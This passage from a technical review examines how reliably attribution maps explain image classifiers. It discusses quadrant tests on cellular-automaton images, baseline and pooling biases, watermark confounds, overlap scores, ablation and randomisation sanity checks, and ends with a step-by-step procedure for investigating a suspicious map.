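A quadrant without the pattern can still influence the score. Suppose a classifier for rule 90 measures the share of the rule's relations that hold across the whole image. All of them hold in the intact quadrant and about half hold by chance in the others, so the overall share is about 62.5%. In a fully shuffled image, the share is about 50% and varies by only about one percentage point from image to image. A cut-off at 56% therefore separates the two kinds of image almost perfectly.

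Away from the edges, each pixel takes part in three relations: one that determines its own value and two that determine pixels in the row below. Because rule 90 is an XOR, changing a pixel from white to black or the reverse flips whether each of these relations holds. In the intact quadrant, all three held before the change, so the count falls by 3. In a shuffled quadrant, each relation is equally likely to have held or not, so the count changes by 3 in a quarter of cases and by 1 in the rest, in either direction. The average size of the change is therefore 1.5.

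Even a map that correctly shows the size of these changes has a signal-to-noise ratio of only 2, because the intact quadrant gets a share of 0.4 and each of the others gets 0.2. If we instead summed the changes with their signs, those in the shuffled quadrants would largely cancel, and the ratio would be much higher.

A network that finds the intact region and ignores the rest should have a high ratio either way. ResNet18 and GoogleNet average their last feature maps over all positions, which is closer to counting than to finding one region. Their low ratios may therefore partly reflect how they classify images rather than a failure of the attribution methods.

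Replacing one shuffled quadrant with a piece of a rule 165 image could distinguish the two kinds of network. Rule 165 gives the opposite result to rule 90 for every combination, so none of rule 90's relations would hold in that quadrant, and the share that hold across the whole image would fall from 62.5% to 50%. A network that counts relations would then reject the image, while one that only needs to find an intact region would still accept it.

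### The top-left corner

VGG19's bias toward the top-left corner may come from its pooling layers. In the standard version, each of the five pooling steps halves the width and height of the feature maps and rounds down. A 50-pixel image therefore shrinks to 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1. The last step pools the top-left two-by-two block of a three-by-three map and drops the remaining row and column.

The one remaining position corresponds mainly to the top-left 32 by 32 pixels of the image, which include the entire top-left quadrant but only 49 of the 625 pixels in the bottom-right quadrant. Overlapping filters still carry some information from the other pixels, but less directly. This calculation assumes that the images entered the network at their stated size.

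In the fixed-position test, the intact quadrant is always at the top left and the comparison quadrant is always at the bottom right. A bias toward the top left would raise the ratio even if a map contained no information about the pattern, so the ratios of about 5 on VGG19 are weaker evidence than they appear. Moving the intact quadrant to the bottom right would show how much of the ratio comes from position. Random positions remove this bias on average, so the lower ratios in the random-position test are probably more reliable.

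### Small patches and few samples

Lei and colleagues used a 3×1 patch for occlusion. They computed their maps with the software library Captum, which, according to its documentation, needs a patch size for every dimension of the input. A colour image has three dimensions, so "3×1" could mean three neighbouring pixels or one pixel in all three colour channels. Either way, the patch affects at most 10 of the 552 relations in the intact quadrant. Removing so little redundant evidence should hardly change a confident prediction, so the test provides little evidence about occlusion with larger patches.

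Shuffling one whole quadrant at a time would be a better test. It takes only four extra runs of the network per image, and shuffled pixels are more like the training images than a large black square is. Shuffling gradually larger parts of the intact quadrant would also show how much of it the network needs.

Feature permutation has a similar problem. By default, it shuffles the values of one input number at a time among the images in a batch, according to Captum's *Feature Permutation*. Lei and colleagues used batches of five. If half the pixels are white, an image keeps the same value about 60% of the time. Otherwise, only one of its 7,500 numbers changes, in a single colour channel.

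The paper gives no settings for LIME. Captum's default is 50 altered versions of each image. Every colour channel of every pixel is a separate feature unless the user groups pixels, according to Captum's *Image and Text Classification LIME*. With these defaults, LIME would have to estimate 7,500 weights from 50 examples, which is far too few. The failures of these local methods may therefore come mostly from the settings, and larger regions might give quite different results.

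### Black pixels and a black baseline

Another problem, the choice of baseline, affects even methods that use gradients. Lei and colleagues describe automaton images with pixel values of 0 and 1 and mention no rescaling. They used arrays of zeros as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and occlusion.

If the pixels entered the network as 0 and 1, every black pixel would get zero attribution from Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, as in a black-and-white tiling. Covering a single black pixel with black would also change nothing. In the first two rows of the rule 30 example, this would affect 9 of the 20 pixels. Rule 90 produces conspicuous black triangles, and their interiors would be blank in these maps. Subtracting the average brightness first, a common step for networks trained on photographs, would avoid the problem because black would no longer be zero.

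For rule 30, this should have little effect on the signal-to-noise ratio. Shuffling a quadrant doesn't change how many white pixels it has, so each quadrant has roughly the same number of pixels that cannot receive credit. But for rule 8 with fixed positions, the two bottom quadrants are entirely black, so Integrated Gradients would give all the credit to the top two, regardless of what the network used. The bottom-right share would be zero, which would raise the average ratio without showing that the map was faithful.

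*Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* lists black, white and the average of the two as common baselines. The average would be the best choice here, because every pixel differs from it by 0.5.

### A different ranking on photographs

Guided backpropagation was the best method on the fine-tuned VGG19 with random positions, but it performed poorly in a related test by the same group. Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues outlined the main object by hand in 1,200 photographs for *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability* (2024). They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by comparing the average attribution inside the outline with the average outside it.

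Santos and colleagues tested ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones, whose training images include small changes designed to cause mistakes. Adversarial training raised the ratio for every method except guided backpropagation. In the adversarially trained networks, the ratio for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient also rose significantly with the network's confidence. Santos and colleagues consider these three methods reliable and guided backpropagation unreliable.

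The two rankings use different criteria. In the automaton test, a method does well if it gives the intact quadrant a large share, while Santos and colleagues looked for a ratio that rises with confidence. They also had less control over where the evidence was, because a photograph's background may help identify the object. The automaton images allow more control, at least for rules like 30, because the shuffled quadrants contain so little of the pattern. Neither study directly measured which pixels the networks used.

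### Vision transformers

Lei and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and no published study appears to have repeated the quadrant test with vision transformers. Rollier, Daly and Baetens (2024), in *Convolutional neural networks for automated cellular automaton classification*, also used automaton images and convolutional networks, but to sort automata by their behaviour. Researchers have mostly tested newer attribution methods for transformers in other ways. For example, *DAVE* uses ImageNet photographs for all its attribution tests, including one that measures how much of the map lies inside a box around the object.

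Suhail et al. (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, altered parts of training images so that those parts alone revealed the class. Vision transformers trained on these images almost entirely ignored the other distinctive features, especially without positional encodings, the added numbers that identify where each patch belongs. Convolutional networks trained in smaller steps relied less completely on this shortcut. Transformers might therefore also favour the easier of two automaton rules, although an altered patch of pixels is a much simpler cue than a rule that holds across half an image.

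The quadrant test would need larger images for a transformer with 16 by 16 pixel patches, because 50 is not a multiple of 16. A 224 by 224 pixel image would have 49 whole patches in each quadrant, so no patch would mix intact and shuffled pixels.

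## Whether attribution maps can confirm that a model relies on the right features

Most images come without a record of where the evidence is. People often infer that a model uses the expected structure in such an image if the attribution map covers it. The opposite inference is that the model does not use the structure if the map leaves it out. Methods that highlight too much make the first inference unreliable, and methods that highlight too little make the second unreliable.

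An attribution map is weak evidence that a model uses a feature if the map would often look the same when the model used something else. Suppose maps cover a pattern in 95% of networks that use it and in 90% of networks that don't. Seeing such a map then multiplies the odds that a network uses the pattern by only $0.95/0.90\approx1.06$.

### Watermarks that show up whether or not they matter

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, measured how often maps produce this kind of false alarm. They trained CNNs to tell cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs, using three versions of the data. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark in a fixed place, so it helped predict the label. In the balanced version, half the images of each animal had the watermark, so it gave no information about the label. The third version had no watermarks.

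The networks trained on confounded data used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on new images with the same imbalance, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on both sets of images. If maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out much more in the confounded networks' maps.

The researchers measured the relative importance of the watermarked area $W$ in an image of $N$ pixels:

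$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{p\in W}|R_p|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}|R_p|}$$

An RIW of 1 means the area gets no more attribution per pixel than the image as a whole. The five methods were deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and splits it among the inputs of each layer. With all five, RIW was around 2 for images with the watermark and around 1 for the same images without it, regardless of the network's training data.

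The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2 to 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge filter that uses no network.

Brightness accounts for part of this. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's value by an average slope. If a watermark brightens a pixel from 0.4 to 0.8 and the slope stays the same, the attribution doubles. If the software codes white as 0 and black as 1, the same pixel goes from 0.6 to 0.2 and its attribution falls to a third. Clark and colleagues tried this reversed coding, which doesn't change how the picture looks, and the networks classified just as well. With the coding reversed, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermarked area less attribution than before the watermark was added, and so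 did Integrated Gradients for two of the three kinds of training. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave it more, which suggests that they respond to edges.

These results are strong evidence that a bright watermark in a map doesn't show whether the watermark is a shortcut or a harmless mark, but weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful. A network that has never seen a watermark may still react to one, since the AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had them. A network trained on balanced data may also need to detect the watermark to discount it. Every test photograph exists with and without a watermark, so the change in a network's output between the two versions would show how much the watermark matters to that network. The experiments also used only one type of CNN and the default settings of each method.

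A tiling has edges and contrast throughout the image, so an attribution map driven by them would highlight the whole pattern whether or not the network uses it.

### Accurate decisions from 5% of the pixels

The converse is unreliable because a network can classify an image from a few pixels. Using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Carter and colleagues repeatedly hid the pixel whose loss least reduced a network's confidence, until only 5% of the image remained. A ResNet18 trained on full images classified 94.8% of these remnants correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full images. Four people averaged 19.2% on the same task, where guessing gives 10%.

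On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used a faster search and found that a network needed on average 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the border instead of on the object, and for one traffic light they were in the sky. They argue that if a model relies on such patterns, a faithful explanation should look nonsensical, and that methods designed to produce sensible maps could mislead people.

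A small sufficient region doesn't show that these networks ignore the objects. Pixels that were sufficient for one ResNet18 gave an accuracy of only 25.8% in another ResNet18 with different random starting weights. Even for a single network, two search procedures found different regions, and one of them favoured the edges of the image. Each region is sufficient under the test conditions, so neither can be the only evidence available to the network.

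*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) reports a search that, for four photographs and five randomly chosen labels, including "gibbon" and "shovel", found a small set of pixels that gave the chosen label more than 90% confidence in every case. A search can therefore find pixels that support almost any label, much as an adversarial attack does, and those pixels need not explain the decision on the full image.

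Carter and colleagues partly answer this objection. They trained new networks on the 5% remnants alone, and these networks did almost as well on new remnants as ordinary networks do on full images. Networks trained on randomly chosen pixels reached only about 50% accuracy. The selected pixels must therefore carry information about the class that generalises to new images.

But some of that information may come from the selection. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask can reveal the label. If the selection hides the left side of cat pictures and the right side of dog pictures, a new network can learn to tell cats from dogs by which side is hidden, without using the visible pixels. Carter and colleagues selected pixels to support the class that the original network predicted, usually the correct one. *Don't be fooled*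 (2023) proves that explanations built around the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is. This fits the finding that the original networks were slightly more confident on the remnants than on the full images. Training a network on the masks alone, with every visible pixel set to white, would measure how much of the label they reveal.

Vision transformers can also classify an image from a small part of it. In *Approximation and Estimation Ability of Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Functions* (2023), one still recognised a zebra with about 90% of the picture hidden. The search again chose which patches to keep to maximise the correct label's probability, and the paper shows only two zebra pictures. The stripes all provide similar evidence, so the network may well use the hidden ones too when they are visible.

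### Overlap scores when the pattern fills the frame

Researchers often replace visual judgement with a score for how well the map overlaps a mask of the expected structure. A common score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the map and mask share divided by the area that either covers. If the mask covers a fraction $a$ of the image and a random map highlights a fraction $b$, they share about $ab$, so

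$$\mathrm{IoU}\approx\frac{ab}{a+b-ab}$$

When a random map and the pattern each cover half the image, their intersection-over-union score is $0.25/0.75\approx0.33$. When each covers two thirds, the score is 0.5, a common threshold for a correct result, and when each covers 90%, it is about 0.82. A random map can therefore reach that threshold if the pattern is large enough.

For a tiling that fills the frame, $a=1$ and the IoU equals $b$. A uniform map that highlights everything scores a perfect 1. A map with one bright tile out of 64 scores 0.016, even if the network depends on that tile alone.

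One correction is to subtract the chance level and rescale:

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

An IoU of 0.5 for a pattern that covers half the frame then becomes $(0.5-0.33)/(1-0.33)=0.25$. No correction helps when the mask covers the whole frame, because anywhere the map highlights counts as correct. The mask then has to mark something smaller, such as the joins between tiles or the centres of rotation.

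Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, applied the same correction to a related score. They hid sine waves, pulses and other simple shapes in random noise, and trained networks to classify the signals by the strength or length of the shape. The location score was better for the class with the stronger or longer shape in seven of eight data sets. They also calculated a removal score, which compares the network's confidence after removing the lowest-scoring points with its confidence after removing the highest-scoring ones. This score was better for the opposite class in six of the eight. Correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a map can locate the shape well without identifying what the network's output depends on. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a network may use only part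 of a shape, in which case a map that covers all of it gets a better location score than it should.

### Checking the map by ablation

In their study of heart ultrasound, Han and Kim measured the chance level by putting random maps through the same scoring steps as real ones. The share of the highlighted area that fell inside the left ventricle by chance was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the frame. The real maps for adults did much better, at 3.55 times chance for a video transformer and 4.20 times for a convolutional network. (The separate figures of 46 to 52% for the transformer work out at only about three times 0.164.)

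Random maps are a fairly easy baseline to beat. The ventricle is in roughly the same place in most of these videos, so a map that always highlighted that place would score well regardless of the patient. Scoring one patient's map against another patient's outline would give a baseline that accounts for this.

An overlap score compares a map with an outline, and neither one shows whether the model uses the region. Han and Kim therefore added an ablation test. They replaced the ventricle with pixels drawn at random from the rest of the ultrasound picture, then did the same to a control region of equal area. If $y_0$ is the original prediction, the model's dependence on the ventricle is

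$$u=|y_{\text{ventricle replaced}}-y_0|-|y_{\text{control replaced}}-y_0|$$

Subtracting the control removes the effect of pixel replacement itself. Using real ultrasound pixels as the replacement avoids a black patch in the image, which might itself affect the model's output.

Replacing the ventricle changed the convolutional network's predictions six times as much as replacing the control region, but the transformer's only twice as much. The two models' overlap scores differed by only 18%. In 62% of the transformer's cases, neither replacing the ventricle nor replacing the rest of the highlighted area affected the prediction, yet the maps for those cases overlapped the ventricle at 3.39 times the chance level. Across all the transformer's cases, higher overlap barely helped identify the videos in which it depended on the ventricle (AUC 0.515, where guessing gives 0.5).

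This is some of the most direct evidence against treating a well-placed map as confirmation that a model relies on the right features, though redundancy could explain part of it. The researchers replaced the ventricle and the rest of the highlighted area separately. If either region alone was enough for the prediction, this test would miss the model's dependence on them. The two models also had different attribution methods, so comparing their overlap scores partly compares the methods.

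In another experiment, Han and Kim replaced the ventricle only in the two frames that experts had outlined. The effect was no larger than for the control region, but the other 30 frames still showed the ventricle. Because of this redundancy, a researcher who ran only this experiment would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use the ventricle.

### Does 99% accuracy reveal the ground truth?

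Synthetic images seem to avoid these problems. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed filled or hollow circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, and the test images used new ones. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers think it reasonable to assume that the networks' decisions depend on the region where the shape appears, so they use that region as the ground truth for attribution maps.

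The design justifies part of this assumption, because the background gives no clue to the class and a network that used only the background could not do better than guessing. But accuracy does not show which part of the shape a network uses. It might recognise a triangle from its corners. If the corners make up 10% of the shape, a map that highlights them evenly is perfectly faithful but has a cosine similarity of only $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$ with the full mask, whereas a map that fills in the whole triangle scores 1. A network can also tell that a square is hollow only by using what is inside the outline, so if the mask covers just the drawn line, attribution to the inside counts as an error.

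Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, describe a network that identifies a baseball bat from the batter and the glove. It could be highly accurate on photographs where all three appear together, and a correct attribution map for it would leave out the bat. To establish which features a network uses, they generated images with a letter (A, B or none), a large box and a small box in every combination. Under one rule, the label depends on whether the large box is present if the small box is present, and on the letter if it is not. They then checked accuracy separately for each combination to which the rule applies.

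Near-perfect accuracy is much more informative here, because the combinations separate the possible cues. A network that used the letter when it should have used the boxes would misclassify some of these combinations. Covering individual corners and sides of the geometric shapes would provide a similar check for that data set. However, even Kim's design does not show which pixels within a box matter.

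When a single object determined the label, most methods gave it more than half of the attribution on average. The gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation were among the exceptions. The relevant object's share fell as the images gained irrelevant objects, even though the rule stayed the same. The methods did worse on rules that combined several objects, and almost none succeeded on every combination. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly all the objects under every rule, so a viewer could not tell from its maps which rule a network followed. Kim and colleagues found similar problems in larger networks and worse results on photographic backgrounds.

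Domeniconi and colleagues used their masks mainly to judge other scores, and showed that a useless map can do well on some popular ones. This map is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel of 0 and one of 1. It does well on Average Drop, the confidence test from the Grad-CAM++ study, because multiplying the image by 0.5 only dims it, so the network can still recognise the object. It also did about as well as real attribution maps on ADCC, a composite score meant to prevent such tricks.

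ROAD, which removes the most and the least important pixels in turn and compares the effects, gave the useless map a low score, as did ARCC, a new composite metric that includes ROAD. On the geometric shapes, ARCC agreed best with the masks, but that ranking depends on the assumption that a good map fills the shape. ARCC was no better than ROAD on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds whose parts researchers can remove to see how the output changes.

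### Randomisation checks

Unlike ablation, which tests the model, randomisation checks test the attribution method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map can't explain a network if it stays the same when the network changes completely. In one check, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

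Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed clearly and passed both checks. Guided backpropagation hardly changed when the weights were randomized. The results for Integrated Gradients and input times gradient depended on the measure. The signs of their scores were soon unrelated to the original signs, but a bird's outline remained visible because both methods multiply gradients by the image.

Adebayo and colleagues use a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions to explain the resemblance between attribution maps and edge detection. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding outputs are active, so it is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge.

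A failed check does not always mean the method is bad. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that if an image contains only a digit on a black background, the maps for both a trained and an untrained network may rightly highlight the digit. They designed tasks where the maps should differ, such as deciding whether the bottom half of a digit is missing. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the two networks.

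Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, added that randomising only the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers do not respond to a pixel, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should give it a low score both before and after randomisation. They also proved that a map of pure noise does very well on the usual similarity measure, because it resembles no other map. Guided backpropagation did badly on their randomisation check but beat the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients when they blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the effect on the output.

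Passing these checks therefore rules out very little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient. Given Yona and Greenfeld's results, even "necessary" seems too strong unless the test images are ones for which the correct map should change.

The choice of similarity measure matters especially for repeated patterns. The four-pixel maps $(1,\,0.9,\,1,\,0.9)$ and $(0.9,\,1,\,0.9,\,1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.994, although they favour opposite pixels. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that, after randomisation, one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. For weather models, *GNN-VIEW* (2026) also compares each map with the input. The same comparison on a tiling would help show whether a map just copies the brightness of the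 tiles.

### When a map exposes the wrong feature

Attribution maps are more useful for raising suspicions about a model than for confirming that it relies on the right features. In Clark and colleagues' confounded networks, the maps highlighted the watermark that caused the errors. They also highlighted harmless watermarks, but a false alarm matters little if someone tests it before acting on it. There is also some evidence that maps can pick out the right object. Yona and Greenfeld paired photographs so that only one determined the label. In their examples, the trained network's maps highlighted that photograph, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both.

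In *Interpretable Tile-Based Classification of Paclitaxel Exposure*, Fletcher, Scott and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell from microscope images how much of a cancer drug a culture of rat tumour cells had received. They cut each image into 42 tiles, classified the tiles separately and combined the results. Accuracy was 97%, up from 75% for an earlier method. The tiling was partly meant to help the network focus on cell shapes, but Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps mostly highlighted fine texture in the background, and the brightest areas rarely overlapped with cells.

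The maps contradicted what the researchers hoped to find, so wishful interpretation is unlikely. The network also correctly classified, with high confidence, many tiles that contained no visible cells. These tiles serve as a natural ablation test, showing that the background can be enough for the decision, which a map alone could not establish.

The attribution maps do not show that the network ignores cells when cells are present. The two attribution methods agree, but both use the network's coarse feature maps and could share a fault. Fletcher and colleagues give only a few example maps and do not count the cell-free tiles. Their test set had 64 images, so 97% accuracy means two errors, and they chose the grid with the best test accuracy from 15 candidates.

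It is also unclear whether the background is a wrong feature. The drug may change the fluid or leave debris between the cells, in which case the texture would be a real effect of the dose. Or the texture may come from a culture plate or lighting conditions shared by the images for each dose. Fletcher and colleagues raise the concern that the network would fail in another laboratory. Testing the network on plates that contributed no training images would help decide between these explanations, which no attribution map could do.

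### How to investigate a suspicious map

Suppose an attribution map highlights only one copy of a repeated pattern. The checks below start with those that take the least work and end with whether the model learned the right features.

1. Look at the raw scores. If the copies differ by only a few percent, the colour scale created the bright spot, and there is no large difference to explain. For Integrated Gradients, also check that the scores add up to the change in the output. If they don't, the calculation is too coarse to support any conclusion.

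2. Compute the map again, using a new random seed if the method involves chance. If a different copy lights up, the classifier can't be the reason for the choice, because it hasn't changed. If the same copy lights up each time, this rules out chance in the method, but not a fixed rule for breaking ties.

3. Remove one copy, all copies, and all but one, with equal-area control regions (for a tiling, use blocks of several tiles). If the label survives without the bright copy, the classifier does not need that copy, and if it survives without any copies, the classifier does not need the pattern. If the label is lost only when the bright copy goes, the attribution method is not at fault. Choose the filling with care: *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) warns that a generative model may redraw the hidden part of a dog, and it could just as easily restore a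 missing tile.

4. If the removals contradict the map, work out what the method should produce for a classifier that behaves this way. An optimised mask should keep one copy if any one is enough. In that case, the map is correct and the expectation was wrong. If the method should have treated the copies equally, randomise the network's weights and compare the maps copy by copy. A spot that stays in place can't come from what the network learned, so the likely causes are the borders, the architecture or the method. A spot that disappears rules out only a map that is independent of the weights.

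5. If the removals support the map, train several more networks with different random seeds and repeat the removals. If equally accurate networks depend on different copies, nothing in the data makes the bright copy special. If they all depend on the same one, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the cause is probably in the data, the architecture or shared pretraining.

6. Test the structure itself, even if the map now looks right. Keep the structure and change the content, as in the tests that replaced photographs with simulated atoms. Then keep most of the content and break the structure, as with the grey squares in EscherNet's patterns. If accuracy holds on the new content, the classifier does not depend on a shortcut specific to the old content. If the prediction changes when only the structure breaks, local content alone can't explain the decision. A classifier that fails either test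 has not learned a general rule for the structure, even if its map covers every copy.
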